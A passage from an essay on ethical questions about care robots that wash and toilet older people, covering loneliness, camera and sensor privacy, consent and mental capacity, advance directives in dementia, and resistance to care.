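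Mihailov and Wangmo reply that less human contact is not the same as neglect. The usual arguments show that people suffer when they have too little contact, so those arguments count against a robot only if it leaves someone with less contact than she needs. Mihailov and Wangmo add that critics tend to idealise human contact. Care workers also mock, ignore and hurry people, especially when exhausted, while a robot does not lose its temper when someone with dementia keeps asking the same question.

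This is a good reply, but it depends on what happens to the time that the machine saves. Suppose a woman has 70 minutes of human contact a day, and a machine takes over 30 minutes of washing and toileting, leaving her with 40. If she needs 55 minutes to avoid becoming lonely, staff must spend half of the saved time with her. If the home uses all of that time to look after more residents, as the Sparrows feared, she will be cleaner but lonelier. Most Japanese services that bought bathing aids gave staff strain as a reason, and a home can reduce strain without giving residents more company.

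A second worry, raised by Sharkey, is that a machine will handle people as though they were objects. Felber and colleagues accept that this could happen, especially to people with dementia, and propose that the person should always be able to start and stop the robot by button, phone or voice. The I-SUPPORT care workers wanted the same thing, and one insisted that she must control the machine and never the other way round.

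The button protects a clear-headed man with weak arms, but it does much less for a woman who does not know what it is for. Felber and colleagues concede that using such a robot will probably require cognitive abilities that many care recipients have lost. She might experience the arm as something grabbing her in the shower. Some human helpers also treat people like objects, but a human can at least notice that she is upset and tell her who they are.

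Averages also hide differences between people. In Schönmann and colleagues' study, women were about 0.4 points less comfortable than men in the personal hygiene scene, and the difference was almost the same with a robot as with a human. The scene did not specify whether the human was a man or a woman, which may have been what many of the women most wanted to know. All the participants lived in the United States. Londoño and colleagues cite a study in which people's own cultural values predicted their acceptance of robots better than their nationality did, so a care home would learn more by asking new residents than by judging from their nationality.

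A history of abuse could matter more than any of this, and it could lead someone to prefer either a machine or a person. One survivor of sexual abuse might find any human hand on her body unbearable and be relieved to use a machine. Another might panic at a strap, or at a mechanical arm that keeps moving when she freezes. None of these preference studies reports separate results for survivors. A care worker would have to ask tactfully which the person prefers, well before the first bath, and accept that some people will not want to explain their answer.

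### What the machine records

A robot that washes a moving body has to locate it, and the sensors that do this can leave a record. The third premise leaves this out because it likens a care robot to a sponge on a stick, which cannot see anything.

An ordinary camera records the most, including the person's face, skin and expression. A depth camera measures the distance to each visible point, which gives the shape of a body without its colours. A thermal camera measures the heat that surfaces give off, so it also works in the dark. Some cheap thermal sensors record a grid of only 32 by 24 temperatures, which is enough to suggest that someone is lying on the floor but hardly enough to show who it is. A thermal camera with several hundred thousand pixels can show a naked body clearly, so a product advertised as "thermal imaging" does not necessarily protect privacy.

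Continence sensors detect moisture or odour in a pad or bed and record when it appeared, without taking pictures. Care homes already keep charts of people's bowel movements, so the information is not new, but an automatic log is more complete and easier to share. The sensor may also spare someone from having a care worker open her pad at night to check it. The overall effect on her dignity depends a good deal on where the alert goes, since a message to one care worker's phone is more private than a room number flashing on a screen in the corridor.

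Older people may have good reasons to accept some sensing, since someone can want privacy on the toilet and also want help to come if she falls. In the Korean survey, the most popular use for the new machines was safety checks while people used the bathroom or bathed, which 32.7% wanted.

Promises about privacy need careful reading. Kohler sells a $600 camera called Dekoda that attaches to the rim of a toilet and photographs the contents of the bowl to check for signs of dehydration and gut trouble. The company advertised end-to-end encryption, which normally means that only the sender and the intended recipient can read the data, not the company carrying it. eSecurity Planet's *Kohler's Smart Toilet Camera Isn't Actually End-to-End Encrypted* reports that the security researcher Simon Fondrie-Teitler found that Kohler could access what the camera collected.

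In a statement published in PetaPixel's *Kohler's 'End-to-End Encrypted' Smart Toilet Camera Isn't Actually Very Private* (2025), Kohler confirmed that its systems decrypt and process the data. It had evidently counted itself as one of the two ends in "end-to-end encryption". Kohler also said that encryption, technical safeguards and internal rules protected identifiable images from access by its employees. According to 404 Media's *Kohler's Smart Toilet Camera Not Actually End-to-End Encrypted*, the company may use the photos to train AI.

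### Remote operators

Some humanoids still involve a human witness, who watches over the internet. Fortune (2025) reported that for complicated jobs, such as cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset takes over the body and cameras of the company's home robot, Neo. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for humanoids that clean homes, in a pilot that was open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026) reports that a person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI. The robots' cameras record the home and what its residents do, and residents cannot turn the filming off during a clean, according to the Russian site SecurityLab's *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире* (2026).

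These robots clean rooms and do not wash people, but the same arrangement could spread to care. An article in The Robot Report proposed stationing humanoids in places such as eldercare facilities and having operators control them from miles away. It acknowledged that this would raise privacy concerns even if the operators were vetted and the data encrypted.

The privacy controls that suit a cleaning robot would not work well in intimate care. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that 1X planned to let owners choose when operators could take over, blur the faces of people who did not want to appear, and close rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms to remote control. A remotely operated robot that helps someone use the toilet has to enter the bathroom. Blurring that person's face would make them harder to identify but leave their body in view.

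1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes privacy as a sliding scale, with the robot working better the more data its owner gives up, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The data most useful to a washing robot might well be the most private. The recordings by Lakshmipathy and colleagues include no washing of the chest or pelvis, so a company that wanted its robot to wash those areas would need examples from elsewhere.

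A remote operator might notice that a woman is crying when the software has missed it, and stop the robotic arm. But he is also watching her being washed, and she cannot tell who he is, whether he is alone, or even that he is there. If she believes that only a machine is with her, she will think she has privacy when she does not.

Felber and colleagues note this difference between felt and actual privacy. In one of their examples, a deceived spouse may be content until the affair comes to light, and then feel humiliated about all the months before. Someone who learns that a stranger watched her showers could feel the same way about every one of them. A robot with a hidden operator therefore fails the third premise even if she never finds out. At the very least, the person should know beforehand when a human can connect and see a clear signal when one does.

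### Test images from a robot vacuum

A machine can expose someone without a live operator. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) reports that in 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed the insides of people's homes to help train the software to recognise obstacles. One picture showed a woman sitting on the toilet.

The reporter Eileen Guo told Marketplace that the pictures went from testers' homes to iRobot's servers, and then to service providers such as Scale AI, which organises people to label images for AI training. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures and could see people's faces. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) describes how these workers then shared at least 15 images, including one of the woman on the toilet and one of a child,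 in online groups where they talked about their work.

iRobot replied that the images came from paid data collectors and employees, never from customers, and that everyone had signed a consent agreement. The agreement acknowledged that the robot would capture video and images, and it encouraged people to remove anything sensitive from the rooms where the robot worked. It also permitted the company to use the material for machine learning. But the agreements that testers shared with MIT Technology Review never said explicitly that other people would look at their pictures. An iRobot spokesperson said that tests involving labelled images had additional terms of their own. The company ended its contract with Scale AI after the magazine asked about the leak.

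Igor, a tester who works in IT for a bank and understood the arrangement, thought iRobot had disclosed the data collection responsibly, but he criticised a system that let a contractor export the images. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs a privacy organisation, pointed out that one person's signature had to count as consent for everyone in the household. That problem would be larger in a care home, because the camera could also record roommates, visitors and care workers, and many residents could not understand the form. Telling people to remove sensitive things from the room makes no sense when the robot is there to wash a naked person.

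### Designs that keep no pictures

Nobody can leak a picture that never existed. The table compares five designs by what they would leave behind after a wash.

| Design | What remains afterwards | Who could see the person's body | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, force sensors and a water thermometer | Times, forces and temperatures | Nobody | It adapts poorly if she moves |
| Coarse thermal or depth sensor | Blurry outlines, if it stores anything | Nobody in recognisable detail | It can miss a wound or a grimace |
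| Camera that processes and deletes pictures inside the machine | The positions of her limbs | Nobody, while deletion works | A fault or an update could start storage |
| Camera that sends pictures to a company | Pictures on the company's servers | Employees, contractors or thieves | She cannot get them back |
| Live remote operator | Whatever the company chooses to record | The operator | She cannot see who is watching |

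The third design is probably the most promising for a robot that has to follow a moving body. The camera takes a picture, a program inside the machine works out where the person's shoulders, elbows and knees are, and the machine erases the picture before it takes many more. Only the positions leave the camera unit. They let the robot avoid the person's face and detect an arm pulling away, and no collection of pictures builds up that someone could steal. The care home still has to trust the manufacturer, because a software update could change what the machine keeps. A machine without a camera doesn't require that trust, so the simpler designs are better wherever they can do the job. A wash-and-dry toilet seat, for example, doesn't need a camera.

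Deleting pictures can make it harder to find out what happened when something goes wrong. Suppose a woman has a bruise on her hip after a robot washes her, and she cannot say how it happened. Her daughter thinks the arm pressed too hard, and the home thinks she knocked herself on the bed rail. A video would probably settle it, but only if the home had filmed every bath. With a log of how hard the arm pressed, and where, the home could answer most of the daughter's question without showing her mother naked.

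A log of forces cannot show a sore that was there before the bath, so a care worker would still need to check the woman's skin regularly. Another person would still see her body, but perhaps for only two minutes, and it could be someone she knows, at a time she has agreed to.

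## Consent, mental capacity and earlier wishes

Choosing a time is only one of the decisions in a bath. Someone also has to decide who helps and when to stop.

### Deciding and doing

In 1988 the ethicist Bart Collopy distinguished decisional autonomy, the ability and freedom to make one's own choices, from executional autonomy, the ability and freedom to carry them out. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) applies this distinction to care robots. A man who is paralysed from the neck down has almost no executional autonomy in the bathroom, but he can still decide when to shower, whether to have his hair washed first and which care worker helps him. He can easily lose that control too, because staff who do everything for him will find it quicker to pick a time than to ask.

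A machine that takes over a care task can leave people with fewer decisions. Li interviewed a care worker in Suzhou, China, whose nursing home had tried a robot that dealt with urine and faeces. People had to lie still in one position while it worked, and it rubbed their skin, so the staff ended up doing the job themselves. Softer materials might have stopped the rubbing, but people would still have had to stay in that position. My Spoon, a robotic arm for people who can't use their hands to eat, gives the person more choice because they select the food with a joystick before the arm lifts it. A bathing robot designed the same way would hold and move the sponge while the person chose where it went.

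People can also hand over a decision on purpose, which Collopy called delegated autonomy. A woman who tells a care worker "you pick the day, but never before breakfast" is still in charge, as long as the worker keeps to her limit and she can take the decision back.

Bhowmick, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Showering Barriers and Interaction Preferences of Older Adults with Mobility Disabilities*, studied how people would like to direct a robotic showerhead. They interviewed six adults aged 63 to 77 who used a wheelchair or scooter and showered sitting down, and six people who had helped others bathe. Each participant watched animations of three designs over Zoom. In every design, the person could push the showerhead into place by hand, tell it where to go, or direct it with gestures.

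Bhowmick and colleagues conclude that participants strongly preferred voice control, but the individual choices they list are more evenly split. Six of the twelve wanted voice and hand control together, three wanted voice alone, three wanted hand control alone, and nobody chose gestures. Of the six older adults, five wanted hand control and four wanted voice control, either alone or together. They liked voice for places they could not reach, such as the back, and hand control because it was familiar. Gestures were hard for people with weak arms, and some participants doubted that the machine could distinguish a command from a spasm.

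A second way to give instructions helps someone whose voice or grip fails, though Bhowmick and colleagues warn that too many commands would become a burden. None of the participants in their study had used a working device, and the older adults had all passed a cognitive test. One of the experienced helpers said her father's dementia would have prevented him from using voice or gesture control.

Some of the helpers hoped the showerhead would let people wash their private parts themselves, even if someone else still had to move them into the shower chair. Bhowmick and colleagues call this supported independence. It fits the philosophical idea of relational autonomy, which holds that people learn to run their own lives, and continue to do so, with help from others, so needing help does not in itself make them less self-directed. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking autonomy in Alzheimer's disease*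 argues that people with Alzheimer's still have wishes and value things, and that they depend on others as everybody does.

The woman who plucks at her trousers gets to the toilet because a care worker knows what the plucking means. If a robot that obeyed only spoken commands replaced that worker, fewer people would interfere with her, but she would have less control over her day. Relational autonomy can also be abused. If a daughter's interpretation counts as part of her mother's autonomy, it can replace the mother's own view. One rough check is whether the bath would have gone differently if the mother had wanted something else.

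### A bath as a series of permissions

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, use the example of a head waiter to show how much a robot would have to understand about consent. The waiter says "may I?" to a guest, who holds out his arms, and the waiter takes his coat. The guest has agreed only to that, so he could rightly object if the waiter then patted him down. Similarly, a woman who says yes to "a wash" may be thinking of her face and hands. Washing her whole body means uncovering her, wetting her, turning her over and touching her genitals, and she could accept some of these and refuse others. She can also change her mind halfway through.

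Sarathy and colleagues take their categories of consent from the law on civil wrongs. Actual consent means the person is willing, whether she says so or shows it by lifting her arm for the sponge. Apparent consent means she is not willing, but the other person reasonably believes she is. Presumed consent applies when nobody has asked but she would probably have said yes, as when someone grabs her because she is slipping. The law occasionally allows people to act despite an objection, which raises the separate problem of overriding a person's choice to keep her safe.

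Apparent consent is a particular risk in care homes, where routine makes it easy to assume that nobody minds. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who has never seen a doctor and hates being touched. The nurse had no reason to know this and might have a legal defence, but the patient has still been touched against her will. A robot that relied on what residents usually accept could make the same mistake every day.

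Reluctant consent is harder to spot. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing as the driver takes her through a part of town she associates with past trauma. They think a considerate driver would notice her expression and look for another route, whatever the law requires. Similarly, a woman being washed may shut her eyes and go rigid when the sponge reaches her thighs without saying no, and carers need skill to read such behaviour.

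Even clear answers come in several kinds. "Not yet" means the robot should come back later, and "only if it's warmer" becomes a yes only after the robot has warmed the water. "Stop" cancels an earlier yes. The table is an untested sketch of how a robot could apply these distinctions during a full wash. In every row, a movement can count as an answer if staff who know the person agree on what it means.

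| Step | What to ask | What to announce | What to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Would you like a wash now? | Who or what will wash her, and whether anyone can watch remotely | A yes, or a move towards the bathroom |
| Undressing | Shall we take your nightdress off? | A towel will cover her | She says yes or starts to undress |
| First water, on her hand | Is this warm enough? | The water is coming | An answer, since she may put up with cold water in silence |
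| Face, arms and legs | Nothing new | The next part, while she can see the sponge | A few seconds in which she can object or take the sponge |
| Turning her over | May I turn you? | Which way, and for how long | A yes, or she begins to turn |
| Genitals and anus | Would you like to do this yourself? If not, may I? | Exactly where the sponge will touch | A fresh yes, with silence counting as no |
| Finishing | Is there anywhere I missed? | The washing is over | Her answer, once she is dry and covered |

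Sarathy and colleagues point out that having to get approval for every motor movement would be a burden. Suppose a bed bath covers ten parts of the body, and the robot asks before it uncovers, washes, dries and re-covers each one. If each of those 40 questions took 15 seconds to ask and answer, the person would spend ten minutes of her bath being questioned, and she would be wet for some of that time. The seven questions in the table would take less than two minutes. Most of them come when the robot is about to expose her, move her or touch her somewhere more private.

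Every question takes effort for someone with dementia, who has to follow the sentence and remember it long enough to answer. She may start saying yes just to end the questions. A robot that asks again after each no puts pressure on her, so it should wait until something has changed, such as the time of day or the person helping. Someone who has showered the same way for thirty years may say "just get on with it", and the robot should then ask him less but still stop when he tells it to.

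A good care worker can skip many questions because she watches the person's face. A robot that is worse at reading faces has to ask more, but questions may be most tiring for the people whose faces are hardest to read. Sarathy and colleagues argue that changes in consent must be able to suppress even a robot's automatic movements, so a "no" would have to stop its arm mid-movement.

### Capacity for this decision, now

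Consent is normally valid only if the person has capacity, meaning they can understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A woman deciding about a shower needs to understand that someone will undress and wash her, compare that with staying warm in bed, and communicate her choice. Deciding whether to sell her house requires her to understand and weigh far more. In teaching slides on advance directives, Pope (2023) notes that someone who lacks capacity for complex decisions may still be able to choose dinner, or to appoint the person who will decide for them. A person may also have capacity in the morning but not in the afternoon.

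Pope adds that if the loss of capacity is reversible, others should try to restore it before they decide for her. In a bathroom, that may mean waiting until she is fully awake or finding her hearing aids. Most people take their hearing aids out to shower, so if a robot waits until then to ask important questions, she will be least able to hear them.

A care home would do better to record capacity separately for each kind of decision, with the date and time of day, than to store it as a single yes-or-no setting. If a single "lacks capacity" setting switched off the robot's questions, a woman who could not manage her money would no longer be asked about the water temperature. The robot should ask even when a person lacks capacity for the decision. She can still assent or dissent, in words or by moving, and her answer affects how the bath feels to her even when it has no legal force.

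### Deciding for someone or helping her decide

When a person lacks capacity, a surrogate decides on her behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the usual order of priority. The surrogate first follows any instructions she left. If there are none, he uses substituted judgment, which means working out what she would choose if she still could. If nobody knows enough for that, or if she never had capacity, he chooses what is best for her.

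Under substituted judgment, a woman who can no longer decide for herself might be given an evening bath because her son remembers that she always took one before bed. A judgment of her best interests usually considers general goods such as warmth and freedom from pain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it can be more personal. For example, a man with a profound intellectual disability may never have been able to consent to a bath but may still love the sound of running water.

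Surrogates may also be guessing when they report what a person would have wanted. Dresser's 1986 law review article, *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, criticises a Massachusetts court that let doctors stop dialysis for Earle Spring, a 78-year-old man with dementia. His wife and son said he would have wanted this. The court cited no clear evidence of his earlier wishes, and he had accepted dialysis while apparently still competent.

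In supported decision-making, the person stays in charge, and others help her understand the situation and her choices. This approach gets much of its force from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), which recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they may need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention called on states to replace systems in which surrogates decide for the person with supported decision-making. If nobody can establish what someone wants even after serious effort, the committee wants the decision to rest on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests. Not every government agrees. When Canada joined the convention, it reserved the right to keep using surrogates.

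Suppose a care home has a bath lift and a shower cabin, and a woman with moderate dementia could use either. A surrogate could choose for her in a minute, while helping her decide for herself might take two mornings. A care worker would let her sit in each machine fully dressed, run the water over her hand and ask which she preferred, then repeat this the next day to see whether she gave the same answer.

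Supported decision-making works less well once a person with dementia can respond only by smiling or stiffening. The supporter then makes most of the decisions, and calling this support may hide that. A named surrogate, who has to give reasons, could protect the person better. Supporters can also steer the person's choices. A robot might explain the choices any number of times, but its manufacturer writes the script, and a question like "Ready for your lovely warm bath?" is designed to get a yes.

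### An earlier request and a present smile

Suppose Mrs Novak wrote at 74, when her mind was clear, "Only women are to wash me." She is now 83 and has dementia. She smiles at Daniel, a care worker, and takes his arm when he comes in. She also smiles at the home's new bathing robot. The home's scheduling system has to assign either a care worker or the robot to wash her.

**Precedent autonomy.** The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of earlier wishes in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). One reason to respect choices that seem bad for the person making them is that people usually know their own interests best. But we also let people do things that they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking, so Dworkin prefers another reason, which is that autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. Someone with serious dementia has lost this general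 ability, he argues, even if she can still make some particular decisions. She still has a right to care that is good for her, but autonomy no longer gives others a reason to follow her present choices.

Dworkin argues that respect for the autonomy of a person with dementia gives others a reason to follow her earlier wishes, which he calls precedent autonomy. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing. If the man begs for blood while his mind is sound, he has changed his mind and should get it. If he begs for it after an accident has deranged him, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy, because he would be appalled to learn of it if he recovered his senses. Dworkin admits that the argument is harsh when applied to dementia, since it could mean letting a patient die who now pleads to live. Other reasons, such as humanity, may stop us from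 doing so, but he thinks we would then be violating the patient's autonomy.

If Mrs Novak's dementia is serious, her smile does not cancel her request, and on this view the system should send only women. But Dworkin requires an actual decision made with the present circumstances in mind. If she wrote the note before a hip operation, thinking of three days on a ward, it may not cover years of dementia. "Only women" literally rules out the robot too, but she was probably thinking of men and had never imagined a machine. If so, precedent autonomy does not settle whether the robot may wash her, and what she would have thought of it is only evidence about what is good for her. If a man could watch through the robot's camera, the case would be much closer to what she refused.

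**Present interests.** Dresser argued in the same year that care should serve the patient as she is now. Illness often changes what matters to people, and those who have lost capacity can no longer update their instructions. Following an earlier choice that a patient no longer values does nothing for her now and may harm her. Dresser also raises a more radical possibility, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that memory and character might change so much that the patient is in effect a different person, whom the earlier one has no right to bind. Dworkin thinks that a person survives even the worst dementia, but concedes that many of his arguments fail if he is wrong.

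Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds that people often overestimate how much illness or injury will reduce their well-being. At 74, Mrs Novak may likewise have overestimated how much she would mind having a man wash her.

On this view, the system should base its decisions on how she is doing. If she is at ease while Daniel or the robot washes her, either may continue, and if women upset her, the system should stop sending them. Staff can learn little about this from a smile at the door, because she may only be greeting Daniel. If the home is short of women on the night shift, it also has its own reason to take the smile as a sign that she is at ease with him washing her. Dresser complained that courts let other people's interests influence such decisions while presenting them as the patient's, and wanted those interests stated openly.

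Dresser's argument is weakest on dignity. Dresser called it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. Anyone who thinks staff should close the door to give an exposed man privacy, even if he doesn't notice, will find this claim hard to accept.

**The capacity to value.** The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between the two. It depends on Dworkin's later distinction between experiential and critical interests, as explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a warm bath. Critical interests concern whether what a person values comes about, whether or not the person experiences it. For example, if a sailor wanted his wooden boat preserved, preserving it after he dies can still be for his sake. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999),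 Jaworska disputes the claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests.

To value something in her sense, a person must be able to give some reason why it is good and recognise that they could be mistaken. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can do this, even if they are too confused to act on what they value. The surrogate's job is then to work out how to act on it.

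The staff would therefore need to consider more than Mrs Novak's smile. If she pulls her gown down when Daniel comes in and says "that's not decent", she still values modesty, and the system should send women, however much she likes him. This is quite possible, since the family carer in the Swiss interviews said shame persists far into dementia. If she says she wants Daniel because he is gentle and asks first, she is expressing a value she holds now, and it takes priority over the note. The table shows whose view, or which interest, should settle the matter as her dementia progresses.

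| Mrs Novak's condition | Dworkin | Dresser | Jaworska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful, but still in charge of her life | Her present choice | Her present choice | Her present choice |
| Confused, but still values some things | The note | What is good for her now | What she values now |
| Has likes and dislikes, but no longer values anything | The note | What is good for her now | Usually the note, though strong present interests can outweigh it |

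The last column has the odd consequence that the note loses its authority in the middle of the illness and regains it near the end. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks why earlier values should be set aside and then restored in this way. If those values matter at all, it is strange that Mrs Novak's love for her granddaughter is enough to cancel her request about washing.

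Franklin-Hall considers a similar case. Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's, walks around his care home half undressed. He doesn't mind, so the managers leave him alone, but his children know that he used to think privacy essential to a dignified life. Franklin-Hall proposes taking each value separately and asking whether the person can still understand what he used to value and why. If he can and no longer cares, he has changed his mind, but if he can't, the old value is still his and counts alongside whatever he enjoys now.

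This approach seems the most useful for washing. As Franklin-Hall notes, the debate has concentrated on life-and-death cases, where following a note may kill someone who enjoys her life. Following Mrs Novak's note usually requires only a change to the rota. The system should therefore send women to wash her by default, and Daniel can still bring her tea and sit with her. If women repeatedly frighten her and she is calm with Daniel, her present distress should count for more than the note. Dworkin would call overriding the note a breach of her autonomy, though he allows that there can be good reasons for such a breach.

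The staff could start by having the robot wash only her hands, with a woman in the room and no remote operator, and see how she reacts over several days. They should not let the software change her request automatically, because a system that counted smiles as permission might delete it within a week. In *Still There*, Carter proposes judging what someone with advanced dementia authentically wants from her settled disposition across a variety of situations. Ten smiles at teatime would all come from one situation, and they would not show how she feels about being washed by a robot.

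This decision would be easier if the home had asked Mrs Novak for her reason when she wrote the note. If her faith forbade men to see her undressed, she had a critical interest that may persist even if she no longer remembers it. If she only expected to feel embarrassed, her reason may no longer apply once the embarrassment has gone. But if a man had once hurt her, she might smile at Daniel in the doorway and still panic when he reached for the towel.

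## Refusal of care by people with dementia

People with dementia often refuse care physically, sometimes without saying a word. They turn away, stiffen, clamp their jaws shut or grip whatever is within reach, and some hit, kick, bite or spit. Nurses call all of this "resistance to care".

When people with dementia refuse care, they protest much more often than they become physically aggressive. Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention*, had observers watch the baths of 240 nursing-home residents with dementia in New York State. Before the staff had any special training, residents called for help or protested for almost a fifth of the average bath and were physically aggressive for about a twentieth of it.

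*What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2022) studied 130 people with advanced dementia and found that those who could do more for themselves refused help less. The people who would benefit most from a washing robot, those who can do least for themselves, are therefore probably also the most likely to refuse it.

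### Symptom, message or decision

Many clinicians class resistance to care as one of the "behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia", along with wandering and agitation. In this view, the disease causes the behaviour and staff manage it, sometimes with antipsychotic drugs. Another view is that people who resist are communicating that something is wrong with the care or with how they feel. They may be cold, in pain, frightened or ashamed. They may not recognise the care worker, or may not understand why a stranger is pulling at their clothes.

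Both readings can be true of the same person, since a woman who has hallucinations can also feel cold water on her back. But staff who accept the first reading may stop looking for other causes. In *The canary in the coal mine*, the woman whom hospital staff kept calling sick had been in bed for the whole shift, and they took a while to notice that she had spread faeces on the wall.

Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026), in *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*, argue that the second reading is also incomplete. They analysed *Bathing Without a Battle*, a 2003 training video that its makers posted to more than 15,000 American nursing homes. The video attributes refusals to cold water, poor preparation and clumsy staff, and shows the same residents accepting a gentler wash. Nobody in it simply refuses to be clean. In one clip, a resident says she doesn't want a bath, the aide offers her a "wash up"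 instead, and the narrator praises the aide's skill. Morris and colleagues object that staff in the video can choose how to wash someone but never whether to.

A third possibility is that she means no. One way to check is to change the care and see whether she still refuses. If warming the room is enough, she was probably cold. If she still refuses after staff have tried a different time, method and helper, it is less likely that she objects only to how the care is given. This test is imperfect, because a person may also stop resisting when she has given up. Morris and colleagues say that they have no framework for judging whether a refusal is authentic, and that they are not arguing against all washing that people resist.

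### Changing the bath

The best evidence that the way care is given affects refusal comes from a randomised trial that Philip Sloane and colleagues published in 2004. It involved residents of 15 nursing homes who had a history of agitation or aggression during care. One group had person-centred showers, which care workers adapted to each resident's comfort and preferences. Another had towel baths, in which the resident stays in bed under warm, wet towels and is washed through them with no-rinse soap. A third group had their usual care. The researchers filmed the baths and counted what happened.

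Gozalo and colleagues report that aggressive behaviour fell by 53% with person-centred showers and 60% with towel baths, compared with 7% under usual care. The British health-guidance body NICE compared the groups directly in *Dementia* (2017) and gives a more cautious account. Person-centred showering led to 0.94 fewer aggressive acts per 15 minutes than usual care (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 1.75), and towel baths led to 1.08 fewer (0.30 to 1.86). Residents also showed less discomfort with both methods. Most of the drop in aggression was in grabbing and attempted blows. The differences in actual hitting, biting and kicking, and in yelling, were small enough to be chance, and each group had only about 25 people.

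Gozalo and colleagues then tested the training under ordinary conditions. A few staff from each home took a two-day course and taught their colleagues, and residents no longer needed a history of aggression to take part. Among the 116 residents observed in all three rounds, the share of bath time with any aggressive or agitated behaviour fell from 21.2% to 17.3%. Verbal behaviour accounted for most of this. Physical aggression fell from 5.1% to 3.4%, which could be due to chance.

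The gentler baths were also shorter, averaging 7.9 minutes instead of 9.4. The share of 101 residents taking antipsychotics fell from 29% to 20%, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and other changes in the homes might explain part of the drop. Sloane also worked on this study and co-owns a company that receives royalties for distributing the training materials.

These results suggest that resistance is not purely a symptom, because the residents still had the same disease when they resisted less. But in ordinary homes, the training reduced distress by less than a fifth. Some of the remaining distress probably came from pain or fear that nobody had found, and some may have come from people not wanting a bath.

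### Baby talk and silence

Elderspeak is speech to older adults that sounds like baby talk. *The two faces of elderspeak* gives the example of a care worker who calls a woman "sweetheart" while dressing her and says "Let's lift our arm". In 2008, HealthDay's *Don't Treat Alzheimer's Patients Like Children* reported on videos that nursing researcher Kristine Williams and her colleagues had made of 20 nursing-home residents during bathing, dressing and other care. The probability that residents resisted care was 0.55 when staff used elderspeak, 0.36 when staff were silent and 0.26 when staff talked to them as they would to any adult.

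If the figure for silence also applies to machines, a washing robot that never speaks would provoke less resistance than a care worker who uses baby talk, but more than one who talks normally. It may not apply, because a silent person can seem angry in a way that a silent shower does not.

Williams and colleagues later ran a randomised trial, *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017), in 13 nursing homes. They trained staff to use less elderspeak and filmed 29 of them caring for 27 residents. Elderspeak fell from 34.6% to 21.0%, and resistance from 35.7% to 20.4%. Both were still well below their starting levels three months later.

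The fall in elderspeak accounts for only about six of the 15 points by which resistance dropped. This estimate comes from the trial's statistical model, in which each ten-point fall in elderspeak went with a 4.3-point fall in resistance. Residents who resisted most at the start also improved most, but some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because people filmed on an unusually bad day tend to resist less the next time.

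*Elderspeak communication and pain severity as modifiable factors to rejection of care* (Shaw, Ward and colleagues, 2022) analyzed recordings of 88 care encounters with 16 hospital patients who had dementia. Nearly all the encounters included some elderspeak, and almost half included resistance. A 10% decrease in elderspeak went with 77% lower odds of resistance, though the true figure could be anywhere from 32% to 97%. Nurses may also use more elderspeak with patients who are already upset, which would produce the same pattern. Each one-unit drop in pain severity went with 73% lower odds of resistance.

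Anyone scripting a care robot will find conflicting advice on what it should say. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 sources and recommends praise and phrases such as "just a quick wash", "shall we?" and "let's". Yet the coding scheme for elderspeak in *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful* (Shaw, Ward and Weimar, 2023) counts minimising words, collective words such as "we" and exaggerated praise as baby talk. How people receive such phrases must depend largely on tone, and on whether the wash really is quick. A robot could avoid most of the problem by using the person's name, short sentences, and "you" instead of "we" when it means only that person.

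Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now produce this kind of speech on the spot, but hardly anyone has tested whether it helps during care. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a 2026 review, found that people engaged more with such systems, but it found no controlled evidence of clinical benefit. To avoid trying bad scripts on real people, developers could first test them on *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026), in which a language model plays a person with dementia who needs help with toileting, bathing or dressing. However, a robot that practised only on the simulator might learn to persuade a language model rather than a person with dementia.

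Preferences also differ. One participant interviewed for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) said a robot should know whether the person "likes being told or asked".

### Detecting a refusal

A robot can only respect a refusal that it detects. Most of the relevant research is about detecting agitation, which overlaps with refusal but is not the same. A person with dementia can refuse a shower calmly, or enjoy one after pacing the corridor all afternoon.

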